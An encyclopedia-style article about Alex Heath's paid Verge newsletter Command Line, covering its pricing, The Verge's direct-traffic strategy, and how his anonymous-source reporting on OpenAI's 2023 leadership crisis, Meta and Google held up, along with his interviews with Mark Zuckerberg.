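# Command Line, Alex Heath's Verge newsletter on AI companies and the people who run them

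## What Command Line was and how it was sold

Command Line was a paid weekly newsletter about large technology companies and the people who run them. Alex Heath wrote it from January 2023 to September 2025 for The Verge, an American technology news site owned by Vox Media. He covered strategy, internal meetings, hiring, layoffs and leadership changes, at first mostly at Meta, Google, Twitter and Snap, and later at OpenAI as well. The Verge, where Heath was deputy editor, aimed the newsletter at "tech leaders who want to be smarter about the industry they work in".

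Heath started out blogging about Apple as a student, then reported for Business Insider before moving to the business news channel Cheddar in December 2017 (Roush, 2017, *Cheddar hires Heath from Business Insider*). He spent two years at The Information, a subscription news site, covering Facebook and Alphabet, Google's parent company, before moving to The Verge in May 2021 (Roush, 2021, *The Verge hires Heath, Lawler, Keck*).

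When The Verge introduced Heath to newsletter readers, the first achievement it listed was his October 2021 scoop that Facebook planned to change its company name within days. The story relied on a single unnamed source. The German broadcaster DW, in *Facebook plans to change its name, claims report* (2021), could only repeat The Verge's description of that source as someone with direct knowledge of the matter. The technology newsletter Platformer, in *Why Facebook is rebranding*, credited Heath and confirmed the plan with its own sources, two of whom added that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had not yet settled on a name. The company renamed itself Meta before the end of the month.

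### The launch and the price

The first issue went out on Thursday 5 January 2023. In a post that day, *Introducing Command Line, a newsletter about the tech industry's inside conversation*, Heath promised an issue every Thursday, a lot of news, and regular conversations with the most interesting people in his contact list. He wanted each edition to be informative, fun and "just a tad gossipy". A subscription cost $7 a month or $70 a year, and groups of ten or more paid $60 a person. New subscribers got the first month free.

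The Verge had already used the name Command Line for a free digest of the day's top stories, sent every weekday afternoon, which it announced in November 2016 in *Introducing Command Line, the new Verge newsletter* (Sottek, 2016). That digest eventually became Processor, a consumer technology newsletter by Dieter Bohn, and Heath reused the name for a quite different newsletter. His was the second newsletter The Verge charged for, after Hot Pod, which covers the podcast industry.

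Paying subscribers got every weekly issue, which carried smaller reports, analysis and personnel news. People who signed up without paying got occasional previews and Heath's other work for the site, such as investigative features and long interviews, the most prominent of which were open to everyone. The Verge also published some of the paid material for free. In mid-2024 its *Alex Heath* page, which collected his stories, carried a short post from the latest issue reporting that the headset maker Magic Leap had laid off its whole sales and marketing division. For at least the first month the newsletter existed only as email, with no online archive, and Heath linked to the previous week's edition from each new one.

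Command Line was sold separately for a little under two years. In May 2024 The Verge started Notepad, a weekly newsletter about Microsoft by the reporter Tom Warren, at the same price of $7 a month or $70 a year, and offered the two together for $100 a year. On 3 December 2024, the site put part of its journalism behind a paywall. *The Verge raises a partial paywall* (Tani, 2024) reported that a subscription to the whole site, including both newsletters, cost $7 a month or $50 a year. The annual price was $20 less than Command Line alone had cost at launch, and half the price of the old bundle. Original reporting, reviews and features went behind the paywall, according to Gizmodo's *Popular Tech News Site The Verge Goes Behind a Paywall* (2024), while the homepage and shorter news stories stayed free.

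### Why a website sells a reporter's newsletter

In July 2025, Nilay Patel, The Verge's editor-in-chief, wrote that the plan was to build direct traffic, and that newsletters were one kind of it. The software developer Willison (2025) copied the remark to his blog. Direct traffic means readers who come to a site on their own or through the publisher's emails, rather than through a search result or social media post. "I don't intend to ever rely on someone else's distribution ever again," Patel added, with a winking face.

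The worry behind this was that a site getting its readers from Google or Facebook can lose them when either company changes what it shows people. The dependence is also awkward for a site that reports on those companies. Patel told Tani that The Verge needed to cover them from the outside, which gets harder as more of the media moves onto their platforms. He called the moment when Google's search engine stops sending visitors to publishers "Google Zero". By July 2025 the site's publisher, Helen Havlak, thought it had arrived. *The Verge Launches New Site Features Aimed at Deepening Audience Engagement* (McMillan, 2025) reproduces a press release in which Havlak called a direct, loyal audience "the only currency that matters" and the company promised several more subscriber-only newsletters in addition to Command Line and Notepad.

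The Verge had such an audience. *The strategy behind The Verge's paywall* (Roush, 2024) quotes Patel as saying that half a million people read the site at least once a week, averaging 14 stories a month, and that 55,000 had visited every day that year. The site had also ruled out one of the alternatives, since its *Ethics Statement* bars staff from making paid endorsements and the editorial team from producing paid content. Patel, who told Tani "We sell our ethics policy," says most of the independent online creators that compete with the site have to take brand deals to survive.

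Command Line's contribution to The Verge's subscriptions is hard to estimate. In December 2025, Patel wrote that the site had met its subscriber goals for the year and that 85 percent of subscribers were choosing annual plans, as Roush (2025) reported in *What subscribers for The Verge opt to pay for*. Those figures cover the whole subscription, and Heath had left almost three months earlier.

In *Command Line*'s September 2023 mailbag issue, Heath wrote that a big reason for starting the newsletter was to stay in more frequent contact with his sources. He sent each edition from his own work address, printed a phone number at the bottom of the early ones, and asked for tips. The second issue, sent a week after the first, already quoted an anonymous subscriber, a venture capitalist, on Microsoft's negotiations to invest in OpenAI. It also quoted a recently departed Twitter executive on the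 fashion for cancelling meetings.

A subscriber list full of technology workers helps a reporter, but it also means that the people who pay for the newsletter and give it information are often the people it covers. That could make a writer better informed or more lenient toward them, and the only way to tell which is to read the individual reports.

### What an issue contained

Heath's *The end-of-year AI rush*, the issue of 8 December 2023, has nearly all the usual parts. The lead item analyzes Google's launch that week of Gemini, a set of AI models meant to answer the rise of OpenAI. It mixes reporting, observation and speculation. Heath had heard that Google shelved several in-person launch events because of concerns about the model's performance. He also notes that the most capable version, Ultra, still had no public release date, and that Google had promoted it with a heavily edited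 video. He then speculates, beginning with "If I had to guess", about how desperate Google's leaders were to stop looking like they were behind. All of this comes within a few paragraphs in the same chatty first person, so readers have to check the wording of each sentence to judge how far to trust it.

Four shorter notes on the week's AI news follow. In one, Heath passes on a rumor that Apple had given its generative AI teams a deadline. In another, he complains that nobody involved would explain why OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, the month before.

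Heath then ran a brief interview with Ime Archibong, the Meta vice president in charge of Messenger. Meta had just turned on encryption by default for the app's one-to-one chats, and Archibong confirmed that Instagram's direct messages were next. After that, Heath printed a text exchange with Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian about the Tesla Cybertruck Ohanian had owned for a week.

"People moves", the section on job changes, has ten entries. Two were news, a reorganization of Meta's augmented reality division and the coming departure of Bill Jia, who ran engineering for its AI infrastructure. Heath gathered the rest from elsewhere, sometimes adding a comment. Spotify had said it removed its finance chief because it needed "a different mix of experiences", which Heath translated as "this is all your fault". This section probably did the most to justify the group rate, since people who recruit,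 invest or compete in the industry benefit from knowing who will soon be available, though The Verge never said so in its announcements. The issue ends with a list of links and a request for feedback, story ideas and "Gemini leaks".

That week's issue has every regular feature except reader replies. The second issue had a section for them, and Heath was still offering to feature readers' commentary in April 2023. He devoted the entire September mailbag issue to subscribers, who asked about layoffs, union organizing, Cambridge Analytica and the future of Twitter, by then renamed X.

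### From technology companies to AI

The first issue, *Meta attempts a work culture reset*, had almost no AI in it. It led with an internal memo about too many meetings, then covered virtual reality games, a chat with the Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey, the year's biggest layoffs and party gossip from CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. OpenAI appeared once, in the list of links. Another early edition, from the first months of 2023, covered a high-tech kitchen bin that turns food waste into chicken feed, which Heath admitted was "a bit off the beaten path".

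AI became a subject of Command Line over the spring of 2023, though not a consistent one. The Verge's *A visit to Cerebral Valley*, from 30 March, reported on a conference of AI companies in San Francisco. Three weeks later, The Verge's *What's behind Snap's big AI bet* was mainly about Snap's shaky advertising business, which a chatbot might rescue, and Heath allowed that chatbots might still prove "a passing fad". Heath's *Google says AI*, from 11 May, opened with Elon Musk's choice of a new chief executive for Twitter before turning to Google. The new chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, was the lead again at the end of September, in The Verge's *Linda Yaccarino was set up to fail*. Earlier that month, Heath had told subscribers that, going by history, the vast majority of the generative AI startups then raising money would never become successful, profitable businesses.

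By the newsletter's last summer the balance had tipped completely. These are the ten issues that Heath (2025) published in *Command Line* between mid-June and early September:

| Date (2025) | Title | Lead subject |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June | Inside Mark Zuckerberg's AI hiring spree | Meta's recruitment of AI researchers |
| 20 June | Meta held talks to buy Thinking Machines, Perplexity, and Safe Superintelligence | Meta's interest in AI startups |
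| 26 June | Meta says it's winning the talent war with OpenAI | Signing bonuses for researchers |
| 18 July | Why AI is moving from chatbots to the browser | Web browsers with AI built in |
| 25 July | Google gets its swag back | Google Search against ChatGPT |
| 1 August | Zuckerberg's 'personal superintelligence' plan: fill your free time with more AI | Meta's AI strategy |
| 8 August | OpenAI gives some employees a 'special' multimillion-dollar bonus | Pay at OpenAI |
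| 15 August | I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco | A dinner with OpenAI's chief executive |
| 22 August | The power shift inside OpenAI | A new executive, Fidji Simo |
| 5 September | Silicon Valley's most powerful alliance just got stronger | Google's payments to Apple |

The Verge filed all ten under AI, even the last, which concerns a court ruling on what Google pays to be the default search engine on Apple's devices. Seven of them lead with Meta or OpenAI. (Nine carry Friday dates, so the promise of a Thursday newsletter had slipped as well.)

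The kind of story had not changed much. Heath was still writing about who worked where, what they earned and what their bosses told them in private, and Meta was still his most frequent subject. But the job market had changed. In September 2023 he had described an industry where management had regained power and perks were disappearing. Three of the ten issues from 2025 are about what companies would do, or pay, to get and keep AI researchers.

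In 2025 Heath also used terms that his first subscribers would hardly have needed. In the 13 June issue, he wrote that Zuckerberg was recruiting for a "superintelligence" lab and hoping to revive Llama, the family of language models that Meta had released for download since 2023. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people at most such tasks, though definitions vary and companies tend to pick the one that suits them.

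The remarks about signing bonuses in the 26 June issue come from a Meta all-hands, an internal meeting for all staff. Meta has tens of thousands of employees, any of whom might tell a journalist what was said. Altman's dinner with a small group of reporters in August was on the record, meaning the guests could publish what he said under his name, except during dessert. Under The Verge's ethics policy, anyone speaking in an official capacity is on the record by default, and a company spokesperson who wants anonymity must ask for it and get the reporter's agreement each time.

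## Reports from unnamed sources, leaked meetings and memos

Much of Heath's reporting came from people he did not name, or from recordings and messages that employees passed on. Readers cannot check such reports when they appear, but they sometimes can later. The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 offers an unusually good chance to do so, because several of the people involved eventually testified under oath in a lawsuit.

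### The talks to bring back Sam Altman

OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The next afternoon, The Verge's *OpenAI board in discussions with Sam Altman to return as CEO* (2023) broke the news that the directors were already discussing his return with him. Heath shared the byline with Patel, and the story ran as ordinary Verge news, not in Command Line.

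The Verge attributed its account of the board's talks with Altman about returning as CEO to "multiple people familiar with the matter", one of whom said he was "ambivalent" and would want significant changes to how the company was governed. Only one source, described as close to Altman, said the directors had agreed in principle to resign and to take back both Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but had then "waffled" past a 5pm deadline by which many employees were set to quit. OpenAI did not respond to questions, and Microsoft, its largest investor, declined to comment. Kaur (2023), in *OpenAI board in discussions with Sam Altman to return as CEO*, reported the talks for Reuters in one sentence, crediting The Verge and leaving out the part about resignations.

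Other outlets soon supported the main point, as Oreskovic (2023) showed in a roundup of that weekend's reports, *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*. The Information had a memo in which OpenAI's chief strategy officer told staff he was "optimistic" about Altman's return. Bloomberg reported that Altman and Brockman were at the company's headquarters on Sunday and that senior executives were pressing the board to reinstate them. On Sunday night, The Verge reported that the deal had collapsed and that Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, was taking over.

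Shear was replaced within the week. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of journalist Keach Hagey's account of the firing. Fortune (2023) reported that early on Wednesday 22 November the company announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board. A week later, OpenAI published his message to staff saying he was back as chief executive. In an interview with Heath at that point, Altman confirmed on the record that the board had approached him the day after firing him. He said his first reaction was to feel defiant, hurt and angry.

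The evidence that the board agreed to resign is much weaker. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who removed Altman, testified on 1 October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a lawyer asks him when the board agreed to resign and restore Altman, and he answers, "Later in the week." He also recalled that on the Saturday or Sunday the directors held a call with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival AI company, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" of the idea than he was.

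The people considering Altman's return had hardly decided on it. A director may have suggested a conditional offer on Saturday that Altman's side took as a promise. But Altman's side also stood to gain if employees and investors believed the board had already given way once. The story's wording also tended to favor Altman's side, describing the company as in "free fall" and saying that staff would "assuredly" follow him to a new startup.

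The Verge's sources were right that Sutskever had been instrumental in the firing. He testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors and had thought they should dismiss Altman. The sources attributed the firing to a power struggle between OpenAI's research and product sides. That explanation fits the memo less well, since Sutskever began it by accusing Altman of lying to his executives and setting them against each other.

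### The letter about Q*

On the evening of 22 November, Reuters published a more dramatic explanation for the CEO's firing. It involved Q* (pronounced Q-star), an OpenAI research project that some people at the company thought could be a breakthrough on the way to AGI. Q* was reportedly a model that could solve some grade-school math problems. *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people who said that several researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The two called the letter one factor in a longer list of grievances. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers who supposedly wrote it did not reply to questions.

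Heath responded in a short Verge news post, *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI*. One person familiar with the matter had told him that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing.

The post also carried a statement from an OpenAI spokesperson, which The Verge presented as refuting Reuters. It was narrower than that. Reuters had reported that Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told employees the letter "precipitated the board's actions". The spokesperson replied that Murati had only described the media reports to staff, without commenting on their accuracy. That is a denial about Murati's message, and it leaves open whether the letter existed. (The phrase about precipitating the board's actions is missing from the version of the Reuters story that newspapers carried on 24 November.)

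*About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, pointed out that Heath had one source against Reuters' two. A week later, The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) cited two people familiar with the board's thinking, who said that no letter had arrived and that it was unclear whether anyone had written one.

Having three people on one side and two on the other does not settle much, since Heath's source could easily have been one of The Messenger's. Each person's access to the facts matters more. Someone who says a letter exists needs to have seen it or heard of it from someone who had, while someone who says the board never received one has to know what reached every director. A director might also have preferred not to admit ignoring a warning.

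Altman did not clear this up when Heath asked him about Q* in their interview. "No particular comment on that unfortunate leak," he answered, which suggests that some of the reporting was accurate without indicating which part. Western Balkans University reposted the interview and, based on this answer, headlined it *Sam Altman seems to admit the existence of “new secret AI project”*. Altman also would not say why the board had fired him, and PC Gamer's *Triumphant OpenAI CEO spends a whole interview dodging questions* mocked him for it.

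Later evidence mostly supports the second half of what Heath's source said. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. The firm concluded that the directors fired Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The new board had a stake in the findings, since it commissioned the review after rehiring Altman.

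The sworn testimony is harder to dismiss because it comes from people who wanted Altman gone. Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, long before the discovery that Reuters described. He repeated this at the 2026 trial, where Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Helen Toner, another of the directors who fired him, complained of a long pattern of secrecy. For example, she said the board had found out about ChatGPT from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*.

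Safety did come up in the dispute. One section of Sutskever's memo accused Altman of misleading Murati about a safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. But that was a complaint about Altman's honesty over procedure, not a warning about a danger to humanity. A letter about Q* may still have existed and may have worried someone on the board, but it probably did not cause the firing.

### A December date for Gemini

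Heath led the Command Line issue of 25 October 2024, *Google plans to announce its next Gemini model soon*, with a report that Google was aiming to release Gemini 2.0, its next major AI model, in December, and that the model was not showing the performance gains its developers had hoped for. Google declined to comment.

Heath attributed the date to "sources familiar with the plan", and it proved correct. Google introduced Gemini 2.0 on 11 December. His sources also expected a wide release from the start, which was only partly right. Anyone could try Flash, a smaller and faster version, but the larger Pro model did not follow until February 2025.

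A reader with no sources might have guessed the month, because Google had launched the first Gemini in December 2023. The issue opened with a report by two of Heath's colleagues that OpenAI also planned to release its next flagship model in December. Altman dismissed the report as fake news, and the model came out in February as GPT-4.5. A missed date is weak evidence against a source, though, because companies change their plans, sometimes in response to press reports.

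Heath gave no source for the disappointing performance beyond "I've heard". Outsiders cannot check the claim against a test score, because it compares the model with what Google's researchers had privately hoped for. Within three weeks, Bloomberg gave the claim some support by reporting that the new Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that OpenAI and Anthropic were having similar trouble. Bloomberg's reporters may have been talking to some of the same people as Heath.

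He was vaguer still about the rest of the industry, attributing the idea of a wider trend to "chatter" in AI circles. Anyone who took this as a forecast of a general slowdown was wrong. In the next paragraph, Heath more usefully reported hearing that the researcher Noam Shazeer was building a separate reasoning model at Google to compete with OpenAI's o1. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. Google released an experimental one that December, OpenAI announced a much stronger successor to o1 the next day, and training models to reason this way produced many of the large gains that followed. Heath's sources may well have been right that simply making models bigger had begun to disappoint, but progress continued, partly because of this training.

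### Meta looks for its leakers

In late January 2025, Zuckerberg held an all-hands meeting at Meta, and The Verge and other outlets published what he told staff. Morale was already poor, and he had recently loosened the company's content moderation rules, ended its diversity programs and announced layoffs aimed at "low-performers". Meta responded to the coverage by warning employees not to leak, and the warning also leaked. In early February, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told an internal meeting that the company was "making progress on catching people", and his remarks were leaked as well.

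At the end of the month, *Meta is firing about 20 employees for leaking information*, a Verge news story by Heath, quoted a Meta spokesperson, Dave Arnold, by name. Arnold said that an investigation had led the company to dismiss "roughly 20" people and that it expected to dismiss more. Heath linked the firings to Zuckerberg's meeting, writing that Meta had stepped up its search for leakers after a run of stories about internal meetings and unannounced products. Arnold's statement did not mention the meeting.

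Meta did not name the people it fired or say what they had disclosed and to whom. Nothing on the public record connects any of them to Heath. "Confidential information outside the company" could mean a product plan sent to another journalist or something told to a friend at a competitor.

The episode shows how unevenly the risk falls. Meta's policy, as Arnold described it, forbids leaking "no matter the intent", so an employee who leaks because they think the public ought to know something has no more protection than one who leaks because they enjoy gossip. Heath offered subscribers anonymity and a contact on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, but a reporter who keeps a source anonymous still can't stop an employer from checking who opened a file. Even Sutskever, a director of his company, sent his memo about Altman as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks.

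Bosworth, who had an obvious interest in discouraging leaks, also told employees that people think a leak will pressure the company to change course, when "the opposite is more likely". Meta gave The Verge its statement about the firings as an exclusive, which was a good way to warn the employees most interested in leaks.

### The contest for AI researchers

By the summer of 2025, companies were competing so hard for AI researchers that leaks were mainly about pay and hiring. Four issues of Command Line from that summer relied on quite different kinds of evidence.

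On 20 June Heath reported, from unnamed sources, that Meta had discussed buying three startups: Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI; Thinking Machines Lab, Murati's new company; and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. None of the talks had reached a formal offer. Bloomberg had already reported the Perplexity talks. In early July Sutskever wrote publicly that he was flattered by the interest of companies looking to acquire Safe Superintelligence, which came close to confirming Heath's report about it. By then Meta had hired his co-founder, Daniel Gross.

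In a report like this, "talks" can mean anything from a dinner to a negotiation over price, and when no deal follows there is little to check. A startup's investors may be glad to see the word in print, because interest from a company as rich as Meta makes their shares look more valuable.

The issue of 26 June relied on remarks at a Meta all-hands, where Bosworth called Altman "dishonest" for saying on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Bosworth acknowledged that a few very senior recruits had received enormous offers, but denied that these were signing bonuses or that Meta was making them widely. Heath's report is good evidence of what Bosworth said but much weaker evidence about the bonuses, because Bosworth was speaking to thousands of employees who might reasonably have wondered why they hadn't received such offers. Altman also had good reason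 to make the people leaving him look motivated by money.

Heath's 8 August issue included a document, a Slack message from Altman to employees about "special" awards for some of the technical staff. Because Altman had the power to grant the awards, the message is enough to establish that OpenAI had promised them. Why OpenAI was paying them is a matter of interpretation, but Meta's recruiting over the previous two months is the obvious explanation.

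The 22 August issue described the authority of Fidji Simo, who had just started as OpenAI's chief executive of applications, reporting to Altman. Much of this was already public. OpenAI had announced the job in May, and Simo had sat on its board since March 2024. Heath was interested in how much of the company would now report to her, which is easier to verify than most corporate gossip because executives soon start describing their new jobs in public.

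### Documents, witnesses and motives

A recording or memo can prove what someone said or wrote, but not whether it was true, as Sutskever's memo shows. Its 52 pages were full of screenshots, most or all of which came from Murati. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the startup investor Y Combinator, for similar behavior. Under questioning, he said that Murati had told him this, that she had heard it from another executive, and that he had never asked that executive about it. Anyone who obtained the memo in 2023 would have had an authentic document that repeatedly relied on one colleague's account.

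Sutskever testified that secondhand knowledge "is an invitation for further investigation". His own evidence has limits too, because he often could not remember details, still had a financial stake in OpenAI, and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But testimony can be used to check other people's reporting in a way that little else can. When lawyers read him two sentences from an article by Hagey in *The Wall Street Journal*, he agreed that he had been waiting for a board that might replace Altman. He rejected the claim that he had expected employees to cheer, and said he had not thought they would feel strongly either way.

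Unnamed sources are safer to rely on for facts, such as a launch date or a negotiation, than for judgments of someone's character. The October 2024 issue of Command Line includes opposing views of Nick Fox, a Google executive, from two anonymous former employees who had written in. One, an engineer, thought he had been "failing upwards". The other, a former vice president, praised his "extreme competence". A reporter who had heard from only one of them could have printed that person's view as an insider's assessment.

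The wording of an attribution can help readers judge a claim from an unnamed source. In its story about Altman's return, The Verge described one source as "close to Altman" and the rest as "familiar with the matter". The second phrase could describe a director, an investor or a friend of either side, but the first gave readers a reason to be careful with the claim that the board had agreed to resign, which turned out to need more caution than anything else in the story.

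## Interviews with Mark Zuckerberg and other AI executives

Nobody has to guess who is talking in an on-the-record interview. The trouble is that the executive usually chooses when to talk, and tends to pick a day when the company has something to promote. Heath interviewed Zuckerberg at least seven times between September 2023 and September 2026, and every interview accompanied a Meta announcement:

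| Date | Where it ran | What Meta was announcing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Decoder, a Verge podcast | Quest 3 headset, Meta AI chatbot |
| January 2024 | Verge news story | AGI as a goal, a reorganization |
| April 2024 | Command Line, with parts in a Verge story | Llama 3 |
| September 2024 | Decoder | Orion prototype glasses |
| September 2025 | Access podcast | Smart glasses with a display |
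| August 2026 | Sources newsletter | Zuckerberg's essay on AI |
| September 2026 | Sources podcast | Muse, a personal agent |

(An earlier conversation, *Mark Zuckerberg on the Quest Pro, future of the metaverse, and more*, went with a headset launch in 2022.)

Only the April 2024 interview ran in Command Line, but the free interviews were good advertising for it. AIPressRoom's repost of the September 2023 transcript, *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg on Threads, the future of AI, and Quest 3*, still has the newsletter's sign-up form near the top.

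### September 2023: many AIs instead of one

Heath hosted Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg on Threads, the future of AI, and Quest 3* (2023) in place of Patel. He recorded it the week before its release on 27 September, when Meta opened Connect, its yearly product conference.

Zuckerberg said that OpenAI and Google expected "one big superintelligence" and each wanted to be the company that built it. He thought people would prefer a lot of separate AIs. A small business, for example, would want one it could trust not to recommend a competitor's products.

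Heath asked why Meta had given away Llama 2. Zuckerberg said that competitive advantage had hardly come up in the internal debate. Some colleagues worried that preparing the release would distract the company from its consumer products, and others worried that the model could be dangerous. He himself brought up the best-known example, from a Senate event where someone had described stripping out Llama 2's safeguards in a few days and getting it to explain how to make anthrax. Zuckerberg replied that a Google search turns up the same thing in seconds, so the extra risk a model adds is what matters.

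That is the right question, but the answer changes as models improve. An assistant that can explain each step is more useful than a page of search results. Heath asked only whether Zuckerberg felt "generally good directionally" about the safety work, and he did.

Heath pressed Zuckerberg harder about people becoming attached to chatbots, which he said made him uneasy. Zuckerberg answered, "That's not where we're starting." A year later, Heath could remind him that people were already using Meta AI for role-play.

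### January 2024: AGI becomes the goal

On 18 January 2024, Heath reported in *Mark Zuckerberg’s new goal is creating artificial general intelligence* that Meta was joining OpenAI and Google in trying to build AGI. Zuckerberg had concluded that the products he wanted would require it. He was moving FAIR, Meta's long-standing AI research group, into the same part of the company as the team building generative AI products, so that FAIR's breakthroughs would reach users sooner.

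He also told Heath that by the end of the year Meta would own more than 340,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the chips most in demand for building generative AI. Counting older and other types, it would have almost 600,000 chips. Heath compared this with an outside estimate that Meta had received 150,000 H100s in 2023, as many as Microsoft and at least three times as many as anyone else.

Zuckerberg announced the same plan that day in an Instagram video. *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent* (Kahn, 2024) reported the video's figures as 350,000 H100s and 600,000 "H100 equivalents". An H100 equivalent is a unit of computing power, while Heath's figure counts chips. It takes more than one older chip to match an H100, so 600,000 equivalents would mean well over 600,000 chips. Heath's count was probably a loose version of the same claim.

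Very little of the news was exclusive, but Heath was able to ask Zuckerberg why he was doing it. Zuckerberg told him it was important to talk about general intelligence because many of the best researchers want to work on ambitious problems, which Heath called "saying the quiet part aloud". Kahn cited the same remark to argue that the announcement was largely a recruiting pitch. He also recalled that Jerome Pesenti, who ran AI at Meta until 2022, had dismissed AGI as "technobabble".

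Zuckerberg had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of what he was proposing to build, but he told Heath that the important part was its breadth, including the ability to reason and have intuition. Axios' *Meta's "general intelligence" quest* (2024) reported that he "waved his hands" at the question. A vague goal can be useful to a company because nobody can say when the company has missed it. Zuckerberg made a firmer commitment to the metaverse. hidde.blog's *Billions for “AGI” and “metaverse”* highlighted his assurance to Heath that Meta would keep spending more than $15 billion a year on it.

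Zuckerberg put conditions on his promise to open source AGI. He said in the video that Meta would "open source it responsibly", and he told Heath that the company would lean toward doing so for as long as it seemed safe. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told The Guardian that the idea was "so irresponsible" and "really very scary", and GZERO Media repeated her remarks.

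### What an exclusive is worth

An interview like this gives the company a well-informed article when its news breaks, with the chief executive's reasoning in his own words. The reporter gets quotes that rivals have to credit, as Fortune and Axios both did. But a reporter who has the news early usually can't ask critics about it without revealing it, so the first story tends to include fewer objections than later ones.

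In *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI* (2025), Ben Thompson of the newsletter Stratechery was unusually open about the arrangements for the interview. Meta briefed him on some of its announcements and gave him the new Meta AI app. He interviewed Zuckerberg at Meta's headquarters the day before a keynote, and had just learned that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had an interview too.

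An exclusive covers one conversation, and Meta can arrange several. Zuckerberg also appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast for the release of Llama 3. The Singju Post has a transcript of Rowan Cheung's interview with him about Connect 2025, where Heath also interviewed him. Stern (2026) got the exclusive video interview for Connect 2026, *Exclusive Mark Zuckerberg interview*, about two weeks after Heath's podcast.

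Repeated interviews let readers compare an executive's answers. About six months after the AGI story, Zuckerberg told a YouTube interviewer that he disliked hearing people in the industry talk about "one true AI", as if they thought they were "creating God". Siegler, in *Talking His Own Facebook*, pointed out that this contradicted some of what Zuckerberg had told Heath. The two statements did fit poorly together, but Zuckerberg had made much the same complaint in September 2023, and a company can build general intelligence and still expect people to use many versions of it. The audience may explain most of the difference, since in January he was trying to impress researchers and by the summer he was promoting tools for people who make videos.

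### April 2024: Llama 3

Zuckerberg phoned Heath the day before Meta released Llama 3, and Heath published the conversation in Command Line as *Q&A: Mark Zuckerberg on winning the AI race*. Meta was putting its assistant into the search boxes of its main apps, and Zuckerberg expected it to become the most used assistant in the world. He said Meta had previously aimed to beat other open models and now aimed "to compete with everything out there".

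Heath's most productive question was whether Zuckerberg had seen the AI boom coming, since Meta must have ordered its huge supply of H100s around the time its share price fell to about $90 in late 2022. Zuckerberg said he wished he could claim that much foresight. Meta had been short of chips for Reels, its short-video product, and he had ordered enough for a second service of that size without knowing what it would be. This account was more modest than the one he gave in the January interview, when he presented the chips as part of a plan for AGI.

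Zuckerberg also predicted that Llama 4 would probably put Meta "ahead of where everyone else is". The model came out in April 2025 and disappointed. In September 2026, he told Heath that the launch had shown Meta was "off the trajectory that we needed to be on", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He had wrongly assumed that scaling up language models would be like the company's other machine learning work.

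### September 2024: Orion

For that year's Connect, Heath tried on Orion, prototype glasses that show holograms over the wearer's surroundings. Heath thought he was the first outsider to try them with Zuckerberg on camera. He then interviewed Zuckerberg for Decoder in The Verge's *Why Mark Zuckerberg thinks AR glasses will replace your phone*.

Heath got some awkward admissions from Zuckerberg, who confirmed that Meta had meant the Orion glasses to be a product and agreed that they had probably cost $5 billion or more. Zuckerberg wouldn't say how many of the cheaper Ray-Ban glasses the company had sold. He also described a possible model between the two, with a small display, and Meta began selling one a year later.

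Meta was also about to test putting AI-generated images into people's feeds, and Heath said he was "still wrestling with why people want this". Zuckerberg answered that this was a small step because feeds already consisted largely of material from strangers. Heath then asked whether talking to AIs would make people less likely to talk to one another. "My guess is no," Zuckerberg said, adding that most people have fewer friends than they would like. In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated video.

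Introducing the episode, Patel told Heath that Zuckerberg had been in a talkative mood "and you let him talk". Patel was thinking especially of the answers about social media and teenagers' mental health, where Zuckerberg said the data did not show the harm that critics describe. Letting someone talk can be a good technique, but listeners then have to check the claims themselves.

By this point Zuckerberg was describing Meta AI, the single assistant, as "not really the main thing that we're doing". The main thing was again many AIs for businesses and creators. Five months earlier he had told Command Line's subscribers how big the assistant would be.

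### "Personal superintelligence"

Zuckerberg changed his aim again in the summer of 2025, after Llama 4. In a memo to staff that Fortune (2025) published in full, he announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new division under Alexandr Wang, and a vision of "personal superintelligence for everyone". This time he gave the exclusive interview about the idea to Jessica Lessin of The Information. On 30 July he published a short manifesto, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, and predicted in it that people would spend less time in productivity software and more time creating and connecting.

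Heath analysed Zuckerberg's manifesto in the 1 August issue of Command Line without an accompanying interview, and he was blunter than in anything he wrote around one. Under a headline about Meta's plan to fill people's free time with more AI, he told subscribers that the message between the lines was that "Meta has given up on trying to beat ChatGPT at its own game." Fortune (2025) read the manifesto similarly, as a pitch for the kind of product Meta had always made to keep people engaged and sell advertising.

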